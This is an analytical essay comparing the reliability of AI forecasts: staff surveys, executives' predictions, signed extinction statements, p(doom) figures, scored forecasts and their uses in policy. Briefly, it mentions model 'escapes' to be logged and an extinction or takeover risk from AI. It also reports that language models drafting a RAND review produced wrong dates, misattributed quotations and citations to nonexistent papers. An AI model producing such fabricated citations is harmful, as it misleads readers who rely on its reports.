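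Selection could explain much of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. People who think AI will transform science are more likely to apply to the company, and those who stop believing it are more likely to leave. The employees who chose to answer may also have been more enthusiastic than those who didn't.

But staff also see things that outsiders do not. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

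A Korean summary of the expectations report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that the two groups held similar views of what AI could already do. This is some evidence against the idea that staff were more optimistic because they had seen far better unreleased models, unless staff answered only about public models. The two groups also drew similar conclusions about unemployment from how much of their own work they expected AI to do. Sacher and colleagues therefore think that the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories of the labor market. When the team put each person's answers into an economic model, the median implied growth of US GDP in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about time savings accounted for the largest part of that difference.

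However, experience with AI can mislead people. The AI Prophecy Index cites a 2025 METR experiment in which 16 experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but reported being about 20% faster. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also judged that a different internal Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Researchers could separate the effects of experience and selection by surveying Anthropic employees in their first week and again a year later, along with similar people elsewhere. If only the employees' expectations rose, working at Anthropic would be the more likely cause.

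### Motives and inside knowledge

Anthropic published the staff survey on October 16, 2026. It began presenting its shares to investors on November 10, according to its *Announcements* page, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was a public company worth $1 trillion by the end of the month. That valuation depends on investors expecting AI to do far more work than it does today. Predictions of rapid progress also help with hiring, since ambitious researchers want to work where the breakthroughs happen.

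The 2025 submission to the White House shows how a forecast can support requests to government. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and for federal agencies to use AI wherever their employees process text, images, audio or video. Both would help a company that trains and sells AI. Anthropic also asked for tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese competitors.

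Regulation and reputation can give company heads reasons to either play up or play down AI's dangers. A company that says its technology will soon be dangerous invites rules that cost it money, but strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more. In 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that Amodei wanted Anthropic alone to build AI, and Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Huang has a commercial interest too, because Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone in the industry.

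Warnings can even attract customers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, says the company's focus on safety helps it win over big business. But the warnings have not won over the public. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that only 15% of Americans in an earlier Anthropic survey of 51,993 people trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

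Some statements run against a company's financial interest. In September 2026, as OpenAI reported that AI was accelerating its research, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A slowdown would cost OpenAI revenue, which makes Pachocki's concern more believable, though a call for everyone to slow down requires little of OpenAI until others agree.

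Company heads have these motives, but they also see models before release, which helps most with forecasts a few months ahead. When Amodei said in March 2025 that Anthropic's models were approaching the third danger level, he could draw on internal tests of models that the public would not see until May. A head start of a few months helps much less with a forecast about 2029. Inside knowledge can also cause errors, since the 90% forecast was close to correct at Anthropic but wrong almost everywhere else.

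A motive to exaggerate weakens a forecast as evidence, but it does not show that the forecast is false. Suppose a listener gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and then a company head says it is coming. If this person would say so 95% of the time when AGI really is coming and 80% of the time when it is not, the listener's probability should become

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 34%

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is coming. If a disinterested insider would predict AGI 90% of the time when it is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't, hearing that prediction should raise the listener's estimate to about 66%. If a company head would predict AGI whether or not it is coming, the estimate should stay at 30%. It should fall below 30% only if the listener has reason to think that company heads are less likely to predict AGI when it is coming than when it isn't.

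Forecasters without a financial stake have made large errors as well, as the superforecasters did about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad.

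## Signed statements, consensus reports and p(doom)

On May 30, 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies competing to build AGI, signed a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The statement gives no date or probability.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, wrote the sentence and deliberately kept it short. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, it explained that people can find it hard to speak up about AI's most severe risks. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, meaning that everyone would know it and know that others knew it too. An anonymous survey can't do this because it doesn't show who gave which answer. AI Impacts had already published a median of 5% for an extremely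 bad outcome, but a worried researcher could not look up which colleagues had given that answer.

Almost any added detail would have reduced the number of signatures. A date would have put off people who expected AGI much later, and a figure of 10% would have put off people who thought the risk was 1%. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the one in the signed sentence. The signatories had compared the risks' priority, not their size. Someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times as likely as AI to end humanity could still sign, because governments have worked on nuclear treaties for decades and have barely started on AI.

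The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. According to the press release, Meta's leaders had not signed.

### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

Two other well-known texts, both from the Future of Life Institute, made more specific requests:

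| Text | What signatories asked for | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Not stated |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |

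None of the three documents gives a probability of catastrophe. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the pause letter, which would have required their companies to stop work, but they signed the extinction statement two months later. Otto notes in CyberScoop that the leading companies did not pause.

The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) mentions that many AI companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". That describes the companies' goal, but a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast by the five Nobel laureates who signed.

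News reports also changed what the signatories had asked for. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes a ban that lasts until the technology "can be deployed safely". The ban in the statement covers development, so a company that built superintelligence and kept it in a laboratory would break it, but might comply with Bloomberg's version. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) opens by describing the target as AI "capable of outsmarting humans". The statement's preamble describes a more capable AI, one that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

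In October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed a more technical letter. They want a global organization to write rules for containing models with hacking abilities and to log any escapes, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026).

### What a signature shows

A signature shows that someone is willing to endorse a text in public, but very little about how likely they think the danger is. If someone calls anything with an expected death toll of at least a million a global priority, then with a world population of about 8 billion, a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction is enough. By that standard, the extinction statement could have been signed both by someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain and by the median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose estimate of 0.38% corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths.

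Signatories may also disagree about causes and remedies. A few weeks before the extinction statement, Fortune (2023) reported that the computer scientists warning about AI did not agree on what the dangers were or how to prevent them. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the 2025 statement. Its preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, so a person could sign it out of concern about jobs alone.

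The number of signatures reflects publicity more than opinion, because it can rise as more people hear about a statement, even if nobody has become more worried. AFP counted more than 700 signatories when the 2025 statement came out, the Future of Life Institute had over 15,000 by that evening, and a Center for AI Safety newsletter later reported more than 50,000.

A list of signatories has no response rate either. If 300 researchers sign, the list looks the same whether the organizers invited 400 people or 10,000. AI Impacts could compare the researchers who answered its survey with those who didn't. Readers of an open statement can't tell whether someone who didn't sign rejected it, disliked the wording, never saw it or worried about their employer. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely.

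### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a long review of the evidence that describes where experts disagree, unlike a one-sentence statement that everyone can accept. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, UK, asked for the report, and Bengio chairs it. The second edition came out in February 2026.

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Australia, for example, nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. The full text (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists writers from universities, policy groups and AI safety organizations. The UK government commissioned the report, and the secretariat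 sits within the UK's AI Security Institute, according to IISD. The report can't show how common each view is among AI researchers, because members nominated by governments are not a random sample of them.

The report does not combine the experts' views into a date for AGI or a probability of catastrophe. It treats a slowdown, continued progress at the current pace and a sharp acceleration as all plausible up to 2030. It also states that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

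This approach lets people with very different expectations work on one document, and readers can see what evidence each side relies on. But readers can't tell how much weight to give each possibility. "Some experts" could mean two out of a hundred or half of them. Suppose a government is considering a $1 billion emergency program that would prevent $20 billion in damage if AI progress accelerates sharply. The program is worth its cost if the chance of acceleration is above 5%, but an official who knows only that acceleration is "plausible" can't tell whether the chance is that high.

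The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. IISD says the report recommends layering several approaches to risk management, which is consistent with the department's description because that advice does not specify which laws a government should pass.

### What a bare p(doom) leaves out

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate this risk. Hubinger's estimate caused alarm that the extinction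 statement had not, even though his own chief executive had signed that statement more than three years earlier. The "common knowledge" had evidently not spread far beyond the field.

Researchers call such a number p(doom). According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *P(doom)*, the term began as shorthand in the rationalist community and among AI researchers, and became prominent in 2023. The article also notes that the outcome in question differs from one prediction to another. Axios lists several people's figures together, and If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies a book on AI extinction, has more:

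| Speaker | Number | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | The next decade |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 50% | AI wipes everyone out | "Undefined" |

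Ranking these people by their numbers would be a mistake, because the numbers may cover different periods and outcomes. If the risk of extinction is 10% in every decade, the cumulative risk passes 50% after about 66 years, so someone who shared Hubinger's view could also give Mostaque's figure. Amodei's 25% may include disasters that most people survive.

Legg's answer also has a condition, because it applies only once AI reaches about human level. To see how much a condition matters, suppose someone gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. If AI can cause a catastrophe only through AGI, the overall probability is

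0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, or 4%

This person could honestly tell one interviewer 5% and another 4%. The 4% is also the risk by 2100 only if the 5% excludes catastrophes after that year; otherwise, the risk by 2100 is below 4%.

Another person might give AGI only a 10% chance of being built but see a 40% chance of catastrophe if it is. Their overall probability is also 4%, but the two people disagree about how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. If a company built AGI tomorrow, the first person's estimate would rise to 5% and the second's to 40%.

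### Hinton's numbers

People most often attach the figure 10–20% to Hinton, but he has used it in more than one way. In a 2024 video, he said he thought the existential risk was above 50%. He didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and "the opinions of everybody I know" brought him to 10–20%. TechSpot reported that in a 2025 CBS interview he gave the same range for the chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans, which people could survive.

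Others have attached the range to different events:

- Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, give it as the chance of human extinction within three decades.
- Axios gave it as the chance of extinction, with no period, on September 9, 2026.
- Two weeks later, also for Axios, Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, gave it as the chance of "societal collapse".

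Hinton may have described different events on different occasions, so these versions aren't necessarily misquotations. But a reader who sees only "10–20%" can't tell which event he meant.

In September 2026, the BBC program *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he believed there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He answered that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", and added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) prints this answer, but its summary follows the question instead and says he told the BBC that the probability was "over" 10%. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), credits the original estimate to Coxon instead of Hubinger.

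凤凰网 also reports Hinton saying that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. The percentage alone does not show this change. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, while the same risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, three times as much. If the higher rate lasted for 30 years, the total risk would be 27%.

### Own view or deferential view

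In his 2024 remark, Hinton separated the estimate he reached by his own reasoning from one that also takes account of people who disagree. Most speakers don't distinguish the two. Deferring to others is sensible if they are well informed and might have noticed something he missed. Scott Alexander makes a similar adjustment to his timeline in *My AI Opinions*, where he leaves some probability for AI arriving after 2045 partly because some smart people expect slow progress.

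The trouble comes when somebody combines numbers that already include deference. Imagine that Hinton's own estimate is 50% and that ten colleagues each say 10%. Giving all 11 opinions equal weight, he would report

(50% + 10 × 10%) / 11 ≈ 13.6%

If a journalist averages Hinton's public figure with the ten colleagues' figures, they get about 10.3%, which counts the colleagues' opinions twice and gives Hinton's own almost no weight. The experts also seem to agree more than they do, because their estimates range from 10% to 13.6% instead of from 10% to 50%. An interviewer can avoid this by asking for both numbers, but few do.

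### False precision

Nvidia's Jensen Huang objects to such numbers altogether. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," he told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein in September 2026, adding that a prediction isn't scientific just because a scientist made it. Hinton largely concedes this point. Scribner notes that in August Hinton called estimates like his own a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities.

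Good evidence supports Huang's complaint. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked the public about extinction, the median answer fell by a factor of 750,000. Hinton and Hubinger have thought about the subject far more than the public, but they too have no record of past extinctions to calculate from.

Replacing the numbers with words would be worse, though. According to Fortune, Hinton said in the 2025 CBS interview that the probability of AI taking over was very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. Someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 99% could both call a takeover "possible", and they would seem to agree even though one thinks it is 99 times as likely as the other does.

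Paul Christiano used such a phrase in September 2026, when he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly in the very near term. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presents this as support for the extinction warning. But "meaningful" could be 2% or 30%, and losing control of AI is a different event from human extinction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change partly solves the problem of vague wording by tying its terms to probability ranges, so that "likely" always means at least 66%.

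Speakers can also give a range of their own, as Legg did, which is more honest about their uncertainty than a single number. But anyone acting on a range still has to choose a number. For example, someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 5% or 50% should decide as if it were 27.5%.

A rough number is enough for some decisions. Hinton replied to Huang in October that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Most people would also refuse at 1%, and probably at the superforecasters' 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. But the comparison leaves out what passengers gain from the trip, and much of Huang and Hinton's disagreement is about what people gain from AI. It also leaves out that people can't avoid the risks of AI by declining to use it, as they can by waiting for another bus.

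## How the sources compare in reliability, openness and influence

The AI Impacts team published its questions and anonymized answers, so anyone can recalculate the 2047 date, which isn't possible for Hinton's 10–20% estimate. The table compares the leading cases on this point and five others.

| Source | Who takes part | Same question for everyone? | Public reasons and data | Can anyone score it? | Record by December 2026 | Who uses it |
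|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Authors at six AI venues; 15% answered | Yes, nearly unchanged since 2016 | Anonymized answers, few reasons | Single tasks yes, HLMI not yet | Too late on at least two tasks | Researchers, press, policy reviews |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 recruited experts and superforecasters | Yes | Group results, summaries of arguments | Near-term questions only | Underestimated AI | Researchers, policy reviews |
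| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) | Mostly invited experts; 7% of those listed answered | Yes, and some questions repeat | Group results, selected explanations | Mostly | Too low on programming and task length | Press, policy reviews |
| Metaculus | Anyone | Yes, with small changes to the rules | Comments, full forecast history | Yes, once a question resolves | Good on short-term questions; AGI date moved 40 years | Press, forecasters, policy reviews |
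| *AI 2027* | Its authors | Milestones changed between versions | Code, inputs and grades | Yes | Too fast for 2025 | Press; the US vice president read it |
| Patel's podcast | Guests the host picks | No | Full transcripts | Sometimes | No overall record | A large audience, press |
| Heads of AI companies | Themselves | No | Some reasons, little data | Sometimes | Mixed, and often a matter of wording | Press, investors, some officials |
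| Extinction statement | Experts and public figures who agreed | One fixed sentence | Names only | No | None | Press, campaigners |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries | No forecast question | Long explanations | No | None | Governments |

Asking everyone the same question makes the answers comparable, but respondents often have little room to explain them. A podcast guest can explain at length, but two guests may be talking about different events. LEAP comes closest to offering both comparable answers and detailed explanations, because panelists answer fixed questions and explain their answers in writing.

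The scored forecasts have missed in both directions. Participants in the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel underestimated AI progress, while *AI 2027* predicted more progress in 2025 than occurred. Readers therefore can't correct every source by shifting its dates in the same direction.

A large audience is little evidence that a forecast can be scored. Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk alarmed people online in September 2026, but nobody can score it until 2036.

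### What happened to older predictions

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of their dates have passed. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected the predictions from published sources.

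Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. These rules can create differences the speakers did not intend. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as dates 50 years apart.

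Experts' predicted dates were often 50 years apart. The most common predictions were 16 to 25 years ahead, making up 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One common explanation is that predicting a date about 20 years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant, with little risk of being proved wrong during their career. But two thirds of the experts chose dates outside this range, and Armstrong and Sotala call the evidence that experts prefer it weak.

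They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of that person's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a person's age and how far away they thought AI was.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating the two groups. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how people reached their predictions, and read "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. Experts who gave an argument or a model therefore counted as non-experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared in both groups.

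Armstrong then compared people by field. Of the AGI researchers' predictions, 54% were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The samples are very small, and the differences don't show which group is right.

Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but defended the wider conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting dates, because they still contradicted each other and many of their predictions had failed. Psychologists have also found that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, whereas someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to learn the answer.

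This defense is convincing for individual dates but weaker for averages, because a group's middle estimate can be useful even when its members disagree widely.

AI Impacts also cleaned the dataset, removing duplicates, survey averages and some biased entries, which left 65 predictions. Those made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. However, most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, too short a period to show much change. The six oldest, from before 1980, were all more optimistic than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of this would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

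Two headline dates in the table would fit the old pattern of predicting AI "about 20 years" away. Respondents to the AI Impacts team's 2023 survey gave 2047, and LEAP's experts gave 2050 in 2026, both 24 years ahead. But the survey's date was 45 years away in 2016, so its respondents have not always given the same interval. The AI Futures Project and, in late 2026, Metaculus gave dates well under ten years away.

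The old predictions also help explain why public figures tend to give earlier dates than survey respondents do. AI Impacts compared public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people. The dates in about half the surveys were later than those in the statements, by as much as 23 years, and the typical difference was roughly a decade. People who expect AI soon may be more eager to announce it, which may be part of why podcast guests and company heads differ from survey respondents, even when all of them are sincere.

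Armstrong and Sotala also separated predictions of steady work, which people make fairly well, from predictions of new insights, which they make badly. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not close because the problem was so old.

### Why a good year says little about 2050

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the first 38 results and their beliefs about risks by 2100. A good short-term record may therefore not help readers decide which long-term forecasts to trust.

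Part of the problem is that people who disagree about 2050 often agree about next year, so their short-term scores can't separate them. Suppose the true chance of some benchmark result is 60%. One forecaster says 60% and another says 55%. Their expected Brier scores differ by

(0.60 − 0.55)² = 0.0025

On a single question, luck typically moves the difference between the two forecasters' scores by about 0.05, which is 20 times the better forecaster's expected lead. The better forecaster would need about 1,500 independent questions to lead by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If the other forecaster had said 20%, about 24 questions would be enough. No contest has included close to 1,500 questions about AI, and the answers would not be independent, since one strong new model can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

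Small disagreements between forecasters also grow over time. If one person expects the length of tasks AI can complete to double every seven months and another expects it to double every eight, their forecasts differ by only 16% after a year, which is hard to detect in noisy measurements. If both trends somehow continued for 24 years, the forecasts would differ by a factor of 35.

Over longer periods, other causes become important too. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the available high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Whether AI companies can manage without more such text hardly affects a forecast for next year, but it could matter a great deal for 2050. A forecaster can have an excellent record on benchmarks without ever having to judge such a question.

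Benchmarks are imperfect measures of capability. Researchers removed an answer option from some questions in MMLU, one of the tests in the 2022 tournament, and found that GPT-4 could guess the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. The forecasters were asked to predict the score, so they were still wrong, but part of their error may have been about how AI companies train models rather than how capable the models are.

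When the tournament's 2030 questions resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute can check whether people who forecast well over the first few years also did so over five to eight years. That would be useful evidence, though 2050 is still much further away.

### What published data made possible

Grace found the mistake in the 2012 paper because its authors had shared their spreadsheet, and Sotala said he was proud that they had. Public code and data also helped people find weaknesses in newer forecasts. titotal could examine *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve because the code was public. Adamczewski used the AI Impacts data to show how much the 2047 date depends on leaving out the other automation question, which the press mostly ignores. He published his own code, which AI Impacts planned to use for later surveys. Readers also noticed that the first LEAP report had presented expected shares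 of a vote as probabilities.

Openness can make a source look less reliable than it is, because its errors become public. Suppose half of all forecasting studies contain a serious mistake. Outsiders find 80% of such mistakes when the data are public and 10% when they are not. If nobody has found a mistake in an open study, the chance that it contains one is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

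For a closed study with no known mistakes, the same calculation gives 47%. The percentages are invented, but a forecast based on a company's private data may have no known mistakes only because nobody outside the company could check it.

The results used to score forecasts need the same openness. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. That score changed many entrants' forecasts in the 2025 contest. Outsiders had less reason to trust it than they thought, although the access doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

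### A review drafted by language models

Corrections don't always reach the people who cite a study. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues repeat the finding that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts. They don't mention that Grace had shown, ten years earlier, that this finding rested on a misread column.

The review is unusually open about how it was written. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the text, while the human researchers supplied outlines, checked facts and revised. The researchers report that the drafts contained wrong dates, misattributed quotations and citations to nonexistent papers, and that each coauthor then checked every reference.

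That check would not have caught the problem with the 2012 paper, because the paper exists and contains the quoted words. To find the problem, someone had to look for what others wrote about the paper afterward. The review also defines HLMI in two ways for the same AI Impacts survey. Its summary correctly describes machines that outperform people at every task, but a later chapter describes machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard. A reader of that chapter would think the 2047 date referred to weaker AI than it does.

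Researchers also make such mistakes without AI, and it isn't clear whether people or models introduced these. The disclosure still lets readers consider a possible conflict of interest. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, yet models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted a review of forecasts about those companies' technology. The researchers saw no sign that the models' errors were biased in one direction, though they acknowledge that different models could share blind spots.

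### Forecasts in politics

The best-documented case of a timeline entering a major policy speech comes from the European Union. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (Paris, February 11, 2025), the president of the European Commission said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." In a speech on the EU budget that May, she replaced "some" with "we". She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they had thought this would happen around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year", according to the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

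More than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement and seek impartial evidence, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties accused her of relying on profit-driven remarks by Amodei, Huang and Altman, according to The National (2025). By mid-November the scientists' letter had over 200 signatures. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that the heads of American companies have too much influence on the Commission's AI policy.

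Nobody can score the forecast exactly because there is no test for "approach human reasoning". On a loose reading it came true, since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and "hype" now seems harsh. But the critics also objected to her method, and a correct forecast doesn't show that the method was sound.

It is also unclear how much the date mattered to her argument. She was asking for a more flexible budget, because the EU had committed 90% of the existing one in advance. A forecast of 2035 would have supported flexibility almost as well. Politicians may quote a forecast because it illustrates a policy they already favor, in which case counting quotations would exaggerate the forecast's influence. The same caution applies to Vice President Vance's reading of *AI 2027*.

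Policy documents also cite podcast remarks. A footnote in the RAND review lists Karpathy's "a decade away" among forecasts that "prominent forecasters" had pushed back, but gives no earlier date for him.

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have generally used forecasts too little. They attribute this partly to the form of the forecasts. If officials hear that an event has a 20% chance, they still don't know whether a new law would lower it to 10% or leave it at 20%. It would be more useful to forecast the chance both with and without the law.

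Forecast dates do seem to affect advice when people have to plan around them. The review describes 2024 exercises in which participants acted out a response to advanced AI. Their recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This effect may not carry over to busy officials, who can ignore a scenario that participants were asked to take seriously.

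### Forecasts and public opinion

Experiments give better evidence about the public. In one with 2,440 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no such forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, and did not increase support for a universal basic income, retraining money or limits on automation.

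Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences. When the researchers analyzed each date separately, only 2060 significantly raised worry, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. They suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable. That is plausible, but finding a significant effect for only one date does not prove that its effect was larger than the others. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, so the experiment could also have missed small effects.

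A long argument may persuade people more than a forecast date does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them.

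These people had chosen to attend, and their starting median was already ten times the 5% in the AI Impacts survey. There was no comparison group, and the surveys can't show whether the change lasted. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, since almost everyone agreed at the start. The two studies measured different things, but in both, views about policy changed less than views about the danger.

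### When a forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts can change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues argue that predictions of fast progress attract money and talent, which may speed up AI, while predictions of slow progress may reduce investment. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how many components fit on a computer chip. The semiconductor industry then planned around the trend, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies expected to lose to their competitors if they fell behind.

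A warning can prevent what it describes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of a serious AI accident in 2030, and the government responds with rules that cut the chance to 5%. If no accident happens, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is worse than the 0.0025 for someone who said 5% all along, even though the warning was useful. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by stating what they assume about the response, as the AI Futures Project did when it began forecasting what would happen without a deliberate slowdown.

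### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasts also influence other forecasts. Sarma and colleagues call surveys, prediction markets and models "independent" approaches, and say that their shared movement toward earlier dates therefore strengthens the signal. Later in the review, they warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead many of them to make the same errors. This warning makes the claim of independence hard to accept in full.

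Consider a podcast guest, a LEAP panelist and a trader on a prediction market who all predict AGI by 2030. A listener starts with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and would triple the odds after hearing one well-informed person make this prediction. If the three had reached their views from separate evidence, the odds would become

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

which is a probability of about 87%. But if all three are relying on the same METR chart of how long AI can work on a task, the listener should triple the odds only once. They become 0.75, a probability of about 43%. Counting the chart three times doubles the listener's estimate without any new evidence.

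Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because people who share a chart still interpret it differently. If n people's forecasts have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.8, three people are worth about 1.15 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 1.25. A large panel therefore gives little protection against an assumption that nearly everyone on it shares.

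Several of the sources are closely connected. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on the METR study in November 2026. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra when she wrote her biological anchors report, and helped fund both the AI Impacts survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for comments on a review that discusses both their forecasts, though they also thank Arvind Narayanan, a prominent skeptic of rapid change. These connections give errors more ways to spread, but they don't show bias.

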